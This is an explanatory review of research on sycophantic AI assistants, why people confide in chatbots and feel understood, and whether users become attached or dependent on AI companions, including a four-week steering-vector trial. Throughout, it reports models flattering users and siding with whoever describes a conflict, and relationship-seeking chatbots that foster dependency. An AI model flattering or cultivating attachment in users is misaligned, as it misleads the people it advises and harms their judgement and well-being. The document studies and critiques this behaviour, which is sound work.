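*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating that experiment, using the same kind of live chat about a real conflict with 2,610 people. Because the researchers were testing warning labels, they gave everyone an affirming AI, so the experiment can't show whether affirmation changed anyone's view of their conflict. They told GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it. An ordinary assistant that sympathised with Daniel could still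 suggest that he phone Maya.

Later experiments support the finding that people like an AI that agrees with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, then choose one to keep talking to. The affirming AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the donation experiment, people who felt that their adviser agreed with them also found it less manipulative, whether it was an LLM or a person.

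Cheng and Lee worked on both of the later conflict papers, so neither paper is an independent check. The evidence for the effect on people's judgement comes mainly from the three experiments in Science. These experiments are large and their results are consistent, but they compare affirmation only with disapproval.

### How much models still do this

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports the newest broad test, which covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations in favour of what the user wanted than against it, and each one, on average, agreed with and flattered users. Giving more considerations in favour is weak evidence of sycophancy, because a sensible plan has more advantages than disadvantages. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2,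 the two OpenAI models in the paper's main experiment.

Anthropic's own measurements show much lower rates. Of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, 9% contained sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic also replayed difficult conversations to newer models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in those about relationships.

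The 25% is compatible with the 51% from the Reddit posts and the 87% from the donation chats because the studies counted different things in different kinds of conversation. Maier and colleagues counted any affirmation, deserved or not, and Cheng and colleagues used only conflicts in which the forum had blamed the poster. Anthropic counted only excessive agreement or praise, in ordinary conversations where many users were probably in the right. It also used one Claude model to grade the others, and the grader may have the same threshold for what counts as excessive.

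*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a later Anthropic audit that ran roughly 4,000 automated investigations of each model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. The audit looked for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition in general, so a model could score well and still side with Daniel.

A more precise test for quarrels gives a model the same conflict twice, told once by each person. If the model tells each person that they did nothing wrong, it is agreeing with whoever is typing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs to compare the chat apps that most people use with the direct connection that software developers use. Researchers usually test models through the direct connection, so their results may not match what people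 see in the apps.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* finds no trend toward greater sycophancy in newer models, which suggests that users' approval is not the main force in training. Companies also train on other signals, and they can reverse a change that goes too far, as OpenAI did when it quickly withdrew its 2025 update. Milder agreement is harder to catch because the people who receive it rarely complain.

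## Why people confide in AI and feel understood

A chatbot's agreement may bring people back with their next quarrel, but it doesn't explain why they start telling it personal things. Often they do so without deciding to, while asking for help with something else. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot late at night to make an email to her manager sound less angry, and mentions that she cried in the car after their last meeting. The chatbot rewrites the email and adds that criticism in front of colleagues is hard to take. A week later, she tells it about the next meeting, even though she doesn't need help with an email.

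The chatbot was available, she didn't worry about being judged, and its reply fitted what she had said. She felt heard, so she told it more. Psychologists have a theory for each of these steps, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Starting by accident

Shi and colleagues argue that emotional use of AI typically begins during practical tasks. They compare it to a friendship that forms at work when one person mentions something personal during a shared task and the other responds warmly. Someone who wants help with an apology may reveal guilt about a fight with a partner, and a patient preparing questions for a doctor may reveal how frightened they are.

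Their most direct evidence is an analysis of posts in Reddit's AI companion community, which suggests that many members had not been looking for a companion. That is believable, but the forum attracts people who ended up with one, so the analysis can't show how often ordinary tasks lead to confiding. Even if only one in ten thousand people who used AI for ordinary tasks began a romance with it, the forum could still be full of such stories.

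Shi and colleagues also rely on the survey and company data on emotional support (about 25% of users and 3% of conversations). These figures show that people confide in general-purpose assistants, but not that they do so by accident, since someone can open ChatGPT intending to talk about a divorce. The 28-day trial they cite, in which preferences for human support changed, doesn't show this either, because the researchers told people what kind of conversation to have.

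A proper test would follow the same users for months and check whether their first personal conversation began as a task. Without such a test, we can say that some people start confiding in AI by accident, but it is a guess that people typically start this way.

### Availability

If only a chatbot's constant availability mattered, people would choose an instant reply from an AI over a slow one from a human.

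Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, let people choose between getting a reply from an AI and waiting for one from a human. Many preferred to wait for a human, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* Those who chose the AI mainly wanted a quick answer or were curious about it. Some people chose to wait just so that a human would read their story, even though they would get no reply.

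The science magazine Nautilus reports that 40% of survey respondents were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply. Their answers are a poor guide to what people do after an argument, because choosing an option in a survey takes no effort and a reply two years later would give little comfort to someone who is upset now. They probably show how much these respondents value a human's attention in principle, though the other 60% wanted the chatbot's answer immediately.

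### Fear of judgement

Telling a friend about a humiliation risks embarrassment and may feel like burdening them. *Mind perception theory* offers a reason telling an AI feels safer. According to the theory, people judge other minds by their *agency* (the capacity to think and act) and *experience* (the capacity to feel). Most people think an AI has little capacity to feel, so they don't expect it to look down on them.

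The best test is by Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*. They first asked 199 American workers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how capable humans and AI systems are of judging people negatively and of empathy. Humans averaged 6.2 for negative judgement and 6.4 for empathy, while AI averaged 3.8 and 2.7.

In the first experiment, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a bookshop and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about it to a supposed coworker or a supposed AI, then all heard the same recorded message of support. People who thought the message came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). In a second experiment with 1,099 people, participants feared being judged by a stranger on a support hotline about as much as by a coworker, so worry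 about office gossip alone doesn't explain the result.

The third experiment was more realistic, and its results were weaker. Raveendhran and Foulk had 448 people describe a bad encounter of their own and receive one live reply, from either another participant or GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. People again feared judgement less with the AI (1.39 against 1.74), but the two groups did not differ reliably in mood, anxiety or stress.

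Raveendhran and Foulk still conclude that AI support improves well-being by reducing fear, because people who were less afraid also felt better. But they randomly assigned only the source of support, so calm people may have reported both less fear and less stress. There was also little fear to reduce, since 1.74 is close to the bottom of the scale. Many participants described events like being cut off in traffic, and someone confessing to an affair would have more to lose.

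It is also unclear whether people tell an AI more than they tell other people. Ayad and Mitra cite an OpenAI study in which over half of respondents were more comfortable sharing some things with ChatGPT than with other people. In one of Raveendhran and Foulk's later experiments, people who thought they were talking to an AI felt freer to express negative emotions. Yet across their four experiments with live conversations, people used about the same proportion of words for anger, sadness and anxiety with either kind of partner. Counting such words is a crude measure of disclosure, though, because people can confide something without naming an emotion, as in "I haven't told my wife about the loan."

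Some of AI's advantage also comes from people misjudging how others would respond. Raveendhran and Foulk cite research showing that people who need support underestimate how willing others are to give it. The woman who cried in the car may be trying not to burden a friend who would have been glad to hear from her.

### Social habits and anthropomorphism

People respond socially to machines even when they know they are machines. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which people unthinkingly applied social norms, such as politeness and gender norms, to computers. Researchers call this finding *computers are social actors*. Someone may thank a chatbot, or soften their criticism of its poem, while knowing that there is nobody to offend. The same habit can make a chatbot's sympathetic words feel like real sympathy.

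Hwang and colleagues note recent evidence that desktop computers have become too ordinary to provoke this response. Chatbots might eventually become too ordinary to provoke it too, although they hold conversations, which the old computers could barely do.

*Anthropomorphism* adds to the habit a belief that the machine has human qualities. A man who thanks a chatbot is being polite, but if he thinks his thanks pleased it, he is anthropomorphising. In the standard psychological account, people do this more when human qualities come easily to mind, when they need to deal effectively with the thing, and when they lack close ties with other people. The last condition suggests that a lonely user is more likely than someone with close family ties to find real concern in "I'm sorry you had to go through that."

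Ayad and Mitra argue that merely asking a chatbot "Was I wrong?" treats it as human. On their view, moral judgement requires values that people acquire by living among others, so anyone who asks for a judgement assumes the chatbot has them. Their claim seems too strong, because someone might ask only to find out what most people would say.

They also found that LLMs' replies encourage the assumption in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash referred to itself with words like "I" in 84% of its replies to simulated questions, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-4.1 Mini's style was warmer and more human-like. The study had no real users, so it can't show whether either style makes people confide more.

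People can believe that an AI understands them without believing that it feels anything, and the experiments on empathy suggest that many do. This may explain how they can feel safe with an AI because they think it has no feelings about them, yet find it comforting because it seems to care. Raveendhran and Foulk warn, however, that an AI that seems too human could bring back the fear of judgement.

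### Feeling heard, and the effect of a label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effects of who wrote a reply and who people thought wrote it. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, that it came from a human or an AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, report that the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, and people felt equally heard by both.

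Rubin and colleagues examined the label's effect more closely in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and read an AI-written reply labelled as either human or AI. They rated the replies labelled human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label made little difference when the reply mainly expressed understanding, but mattered more when the reply emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. People also gave lower ratings to a "human" reply if they suspected an AI had helped write it.

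*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first of these studies with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label made a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Both groups still rated the replies highly for empathy, averaging about 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label.

An AI label also makes medical advice seem less empathic. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations lower on empathy when its label said "AI" instead of "human". A label saying that a human and an AI had written it together lowered the rating almost as much.

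So some headlines report that people find AI more empathic than humans, and others that they prefer human empathy. Both can be right, because they describe different comparisons. Let *T* be how much higher people rate the AI's text than the human's when both carry the same label, and let *L* be how much an AI label lowers the rating of a given text. If the two effects simply add up, then with honest labels

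AI's lead over the human = *T* − *L*

In Yin and colleagues' experiment, *T* and *L* were about equal. Rubin and colleagues measured only *L*, so their main result shows that people value a reply more if they think a human wrote it, not that humans write better replies.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured both for relationship advice. They took 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. In the first experiment, 641 people rated some of these texts on a five-point scale:

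| Rating | Human text, labelled human | AI text, labelled human | AI text, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the advice | 3.64 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Writer seems to recognise the friend's feelings | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Writer seems motivated to engage with empathy | 3.96 | 4.32 | 4.13 |
| Writer seems to have had similar feelings or experiences | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.23 |

For overall quality, *T* is 0.49 and *L* is 0.22, so the AI is still rated 0.27 higher than the human when the labels are accurate. The human is rated 0.23 higher on having had similar feelings or experiences, but none of the differences on that rating was statistically reliable.

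This experiment probably understates *L*, because the labels were easy to miss. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of the original 931 participants for misremembering what they had been told about the writer. In a second experiment with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page. The AI label then lowered the quality rating by 0.31 points, but the AI's text raised it by 0.59, so an honestly labelled AI would still score about 0.28 points higher than an honestly labelled human. For shared feelings, the text made no reliable difference and the AI label lowered the rating by 0.33 points.

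These results fit Rubin and colleagues' finding that people readily accept that an AI understands them but doubt that it shares their feelings. The results are limited because Festor and colleagues chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, and their participants judged advice about somebody else's breakup. Someone going through a breakup may care more about who is replying.

### Choosing a human but rating the AI higher

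In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether to receive sympathy from a human or an AI. In the first three studies, participants imagined a series of events, such as a father's sudden death. For each event, they picked a card from one of two decks, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI".

Participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in these studies. In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose the human 58% of the time. This preference is fairly mild, and about a quarter of the 148 chose the AI for most of their situations.

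Yet people in all four studies rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said they felt more heard. The gap varied with who wrote the human replies. In the first study, five undergraduate assistants each wrote 40 of the human replies, and the AI led by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale. When trained crisis responders and other writers chosen for their empathy wrote the human replies, the AI's lead in empathy fell to 0.18. In the fourth study, where strangers replied to participants' real situations, the lead was 0.26.

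An LLM's advantage is therefore partly that the effort behind its replies doesn't vary. Participants even thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. None of the replies in these studies came from friends, who might write more clumsily but could mention the father by name.

The choices and the ratings probably measure different things. People can choose a human because they value being in another person's thoughts, and still think the AI wrote the better paragraph. Participants also chose which situations to send to each source, so they may have saved the hardest ones for humans.

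Low expectations help the AI too. Raveendhran and Foulk had 499 people talk to GPT-4o about a bad encounter and told half of them that they were talking to a trained hotline worker. Participants then rated the empathy they received on a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". The average was 72 when the chatbot was presented as an AI and 65 when it was presented as a human.

The question here was different from Rubin and colleagues', which is why the results look opposite. If someone expects an AI to score 3 out of 10 and it scores 6, it exceeds their expectations by more than a human who was expected to score 7 and scored 8, even though the human's score is higher.

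In another experiment with the same design, 294 people also rated support supposedly from an AI as more effective, which is harder to reconcile with the label penalty. The question's wording may explain this result, because people rated how far they could "really count on this form of support" after future bad encounters, and a chatbot is easier to count on than a particular hotline worker. When Raveendhran and Foulk used real human supporters, effectiveness ratings did not reliably differ.

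They also point out that the advantage may fade as people get used to AI and expect more of it. A woman who was pleasantly surprised by a kind remark about her meeting will be less surprised once she has heard many like it.

### Disclosure in one direction

*Social penetration theory* holds that people grow closer through repeated contact in which they gradually tell each other more personal things. That closeness makes further disclosure easier. Among friends, disclosure is also an exchange. If the woman tells a colleague that she cried in the car, and the colleague admits doing the same last year, each has trusted the other with something personal.

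A chatbot has no personal past to talk about. It can invent one, or it can ask questions and respond to the answers without sharing anything about itself. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested how close people feel to a partner whose answers come from either a human or an LLM. The 492 participants took part in a text version of the *Fast Friends* procedure, in which two strangers answer increasingly personal questions. In emotional conversations, they felt closer to the LLM than to the human partners, but only when they thought the LLM was human.

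An LLM can therefore write a convincing personal disclosure. The disclosure is less effective when people know an LLM wrote it, perhaps because they no longer take it as a sign of trust. A chatbot that says it cried at work takes none of the small risk a colleague would take by admitting the same thing.

Confiding in someone may bring relief even if the listener shares nothing in return. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a 25-minute emotional conversation benefited people whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. A chatbot that only listens and asks good questions could provide much of that relief. But friendship also involves knowing about someone else's life and being useful to them in return, which a chatbot can't offer.

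Yet some people do feel close to a companion they know is an AI. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 users of companion chatbots and followed 110 of them as they talked to a new chatbot over four weeks. They found that a companion's psychological impact was most strongly linked to how capable of thinking and acting it seemed, how engaged users were, and how aware of them it seemed. These are correlations, so strong attachment may also lead people to see their companion as more capable and aware. But the findings suggest that a chatbot's attention to users can partly make up for its lack of experiences to share in return.

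## How attachment grows with repeated use

People can enjoy a chatbot's attention without missing it when it's gone. Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, so people tend to go back to what they enjoy.

People sometimes keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it. Suppose a man downloads a puzzle game in January and loves it. By March he finds it dull, yet he opens it on every bus journey and gets restless if his phone is flat. This is a warning sign of dependence, because boredom would normally have made him stop. In rare, severe cases, such as drug abuse or gambling, people pursue something even as it ruins their health or finances. More often, the habit takes up time they could have spent sleeping, exercising or seeing friends.

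Fading pleasure alone doesn't show dependence. The excitement of a new marriage also fades, but Kirk and colleagues point out that a healthy bond deepens as this happens and brings lasting benefits. A study of dependence on chatbots therefore has to track pleasure, wanting and benefit in the same people, as their month-long trial did.

### Steering the chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to vary a chatbot's *relationship-seeking behaviour*, the displays of personality, emotion and personal interest that invite a social bond. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows interest in the user's life, while a relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal.

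They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *steering vector* is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

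The number λ sets how relationship-seeking the model is. In the trial, it ranged from −1 (most relationship-avoiding) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). At 0, the model behaves as usual.

The researchers found the vector using almost 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

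The researchers steered the model instead of using the simpler method of telling it to be friendly, because users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. In simulations where users asked for a different style mid-conversation, the scores of models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's scores moved by less than 0.25.

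However, the vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. As λ went from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot probably got more agreement as well as more warmth, and the trial can't separate their effects.

### Four weeks of conversations

In the main study, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end.

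In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

The table compares people in the main study who had a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not reliable) |
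| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

#### Liking

In the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from rising ratings for the relationship-avoiding chatbots, which gained 0.19 points per session. Ratings for the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month.

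Companies often train models on people's reactions to single conversations. Kirk and colleagues argue that these reactions overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot after a few weeks.

#### Wanting

The study's main measure of attachment was *separation distress*, which here means how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. It was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. It also rose by 1.92 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster with more relationship-seeking chatbots.

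Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it doesn't clearly show attachment building up steadily. If people are attached, separation distress should appear at that point. Some people may also have been sorry to lose an easy job, since the study paid £12 an hour. But everyone got the same rate, so pay can't explain the six-point gap between the chatbots.

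Meanwhile, people's sense of being connected and understood fell by 1.70 points a week over the month, and it fell faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Kirk and colleagues see this as the crucial difference from a maturing friendship, in which people come to understand each other better.

Sadness at an ending is an imperfect measure of wanting more, because someone can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another. Asking whether people intend to seek AI companionship in the future is a better measure. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised that intention by 5.8 points, and emotional conversations raised it by 7.5 points compared with political ones.

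The researchers also tested how participants acted by telling them at the end that the servers would shut down, and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. 44% still did so, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who finished immediately.

Some of those goodbyes were surely just politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were half as high after a single conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. Relationship-seeking chatbots as a group did not get reliably more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other versions.

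#### Too much friendliness

Liking, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at moderate strength (λ around 0.5). At full strength, the chatbot put people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the *uncanny valley*, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human.

They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at λ = 0.28. If the result carries over, making ordinary assistants somewhat friendlier would make people more attached to them. But the trial tested only strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the relationship-seeking side of the scale, so the true peak could be well above or below 0.5.

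#### One conversation or twenty

A single conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no reliable effect a month later on people's intention to seek AI companionship. This suggests that repeated use is needed to create the demand. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the main study or the single-conversation study, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

People in the main study also answered right after their last conversation, while those in the other study had gone about a month without the chatbot. A daily user might lose interest after a month away too. The comparison of goodbyes avoids this problem because both groups made that choice right after talking to the chatbot.

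### Mood, memory and beliefs about AI

Relationship-seeking chatbots put people in a slightly better mood immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no discernible effect on either of the trial's two measures of psychosocial health, one combining depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the other combining loneliness and social connection. The plausible effect on the first measure ranged from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so the trial would probably have detected even a small benefit.

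People who discussed emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, while the politics group's was slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful, although this again relies on comparing the two studies. Neither study had a group that avoided AI from the beginning, and four weeks is too short to reveal slow changes, which year-long studies of well-being are better suited to detecting.

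Giving the chatbot memory made surprisingly little difference. People noticed the memory, rating chatbots that had it 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for those without it. But memory had no effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their psychosocial health, though it made the chatbot seem about three points more like a friend. One explanation is that people can mistake friendliness for memory, since relationship-seeking chatbots seemed more personalised even without memory.

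The trial also changed what people believed about AI in general. People who used relationship-seeking chatbots rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher for *seeming* conscious. They also scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI *is* conscious, which covered feelings, self-awareness and pain, though most people still thought it isn't. After a single conversation, the difference on whether AI is conscious was 0.9 points and not statistically reliable.

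### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

Averages can hide a group of people whose liking fell while their wanting grew. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated whether each person's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and wanting (their separation distress) rose or fell over the month:

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | rose | rose | 45.2% |
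| Disengagement | fell | fell | 18.1% |
| Satiation | rose | fell | 13.8% |
| Dependency | fell | rose | 23.0% |

The 23.0% is less alarming than it looks because the profiles depend only on the direction of change. Someone whose liking fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point counts as showing dependency.

Some people would also fall in this group by chance. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two were independent, about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would show both. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting mostly moved together, as they normally do.

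The randomised comparison is better evidence. It shows that relationship-seeking chatbots made the dependency profile more common, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The researchers turned this into a *number needed to harm*, which is how many people have to be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

If 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding chatbot fit the profile, the odds of fitting it are 0.21/0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340, a risk of 0.340/1.340, or about 25.4%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 23 people.

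The number was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, the combination closest to real companion use, with people who had neither. The odds ratio for that comparison was 1.70, which would raise a base rate of 18% to about 27%.

These results are weaker than the precise numbers make them seem. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase, and the result for relationship-seeking chatbots would be borderline on an ordinary two-sided test. The "harm" is also a pattern in questionnaire answers, so someone could be counted in the extra 1 in 23 without having lost sleep, skipped work or neglected a friend.

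### People who already have companions

Companion users choose their chatbot, unlike participants in the trial, and their bonds seem to develop differently. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes interviews by Skjuve and colleagues in which users came to trust their companions more and disclose more to them over time. Participants in the trial, by contrast, felt less and less understood. One likely reason for the difference is that companion users who get bored delete the app, leaving researchers to interview those whose relationships are going well.

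The same paper cites a survey in which people who used AI companions more often were more attached to them. More attached people had greater well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. Frequent use may cause attachment, but attached people would also use their companions more.

In the four-week study by Hwang and colleagues, companion users at first saw the new, generic chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week. Some of what people see in a companion may therefore come from their own habits and expectations, which they can bring to a new chatbot within a few conversations.

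### AI companions as attachment figures

*Attachment theory* began as an account of how infants bond with their caregivers. According to the theory, distress leads people to seek an *attachment figure*, someone they see as reliable and protective. Psychologists later extended the theory to adult relationships and to people's bonds with pets, celebrities and objects.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that AI companions belong on this list because their users show all four established markers of attachment:

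- *Proximity maintenance* means trying to stay close to the figure. Some of the 14 Replika users in one interview study kept the app open while they worked or talked to it before bed. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.
- *Separation distress* is sadness or longing when the figure is gone. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet, and Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality.
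- A *safe haven* is a source of comfort in distress. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.
- A *secure base* gives people the confidence to explore and act on their own. In the same survey, 18% had used companions to practise social interactions. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university.

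De Freitas concedes that the evidence for chatbots serving as a secure base is the most tentative. A teenager who rehearses asking someone out with a chatbot may be using it only for practice, without relying on it for emotional security.

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects because they combine features that other attachment figures have only in part. A celebrity can't reply, a pet can't talk, and a friend is sometimes unavailable or critical, while a companion answers at any hour, seems to empathise and rarely judges. But these features don't show how strong the bond is, and users ranked their companions below a family member for closeness and below a pet for mourning. The evidence shows that companions rank above other technologies, which is a weaker claim than "hyper" implies.

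The more original part of the argument is about *caregiving*, the drive to comfort someone who seems distressed. Companions can express needs of their own, so users may feel responsible for them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports an interview with a woman who told her companion every morning that she loved him, but he kept asking whether she really did. According to De Freitas, a user who leaves such a companion loses a source of comfort and also feels they are abandoning someone who needs them.

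### The dispute over attachment and addiction

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more sceptical review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. They concluded that people can form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

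The review uses the same four markers of attachment as De Freitas, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much evidence is enough. De Freitas takes evidence for the markers from different studies, with proximity from interviews, separation distress from surveys and forum posts, and a secure base from students. These studies show that each marker occurs in some people, but not whether the same people show all four towards the same companion. For example, one person might talk to Replika every night out of boredom, while another might turn to it only after an argument.

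The sceptics' case also has gaps. Twelve studies that fail to show attachment are weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The review team lost the records of its original literature search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which it does not present as complete. The review also stops at 2025 and covers remote-controlled and animal-like robots as well as LLM chatbots.

Showing addiction requires different evidence from showing attachment. Dolan explains that problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't meet this definition.

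Many studies don't clearly separate emotional dependence on AI from practical dependence. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Most of the studies were one-off surveys, and more than half sampled students. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some researchers write their own questionnaires around symptoms of addiction, such as craving and withdrawal, and that these questionnaires may confuse the two kinds of dependence. For example, a student who panics when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline could score high on withdrawal without feeling any affection for it.

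The UK trial doesn't show addiction either, although *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk from the AI Security Institute, describes "addiction-like patterns". Participants talked to the chatbot for a few minutes a day because the researchers paid them to, so they had no chance to lose control of how much they used it. Kirk and colleagues note that their most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off, whereas a higher dose usually makes an addiction worse.

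Some people describe their chatbot use as something close to addiction. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that many users found they couldn't stay away through willpower alone. Substitutes such as drawing or writing fan fiction helped those hooked on role-play. These accounts come from people who already saw their use as a problem, so they can't show how common the problem is.

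Severe reactions may be concentrated in a few people. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found 27 expressions of attachment distress in companion transcripts, all in two transcripts (2.8% of the total). But transcripts could easily miss such distress because they record people while they still have their companion.

Some companion users are probably attached in the full sense, since people form attachments to pets and even objects, and companions offer more in return. The case for a distinct addiction is weaker. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, likewise finds that the evidence doesn't establish that emotional dependency on companions is a clinical disorder.

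### Evidence that would settle it

To test for attachment, researchers would have to measure all four markers in the same AI companion users over several months, and ask them the same questions about a close friend, a pet and a favourite game. They could also randomly assign users to go a week without either their AI companion or the game. If the two groups missed what they gave up about equally, habit would be the better explanation.

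An attachment figure is also hard to replace. A child who wants her mother isn't satisfied with an equally kind stranger. Researchers could test this in users by putting them under mild stress and then letting them talk to either their own companion or an equally capable chatbot with a different name and personality. If both comforted users equally well, that would mean users value a kind of conversation rather than a particular companion. Hwang and colleagues' results slightly favor that interpretation, but their study measured how people saw the new chatbot, and nobody had to give up their own companion.

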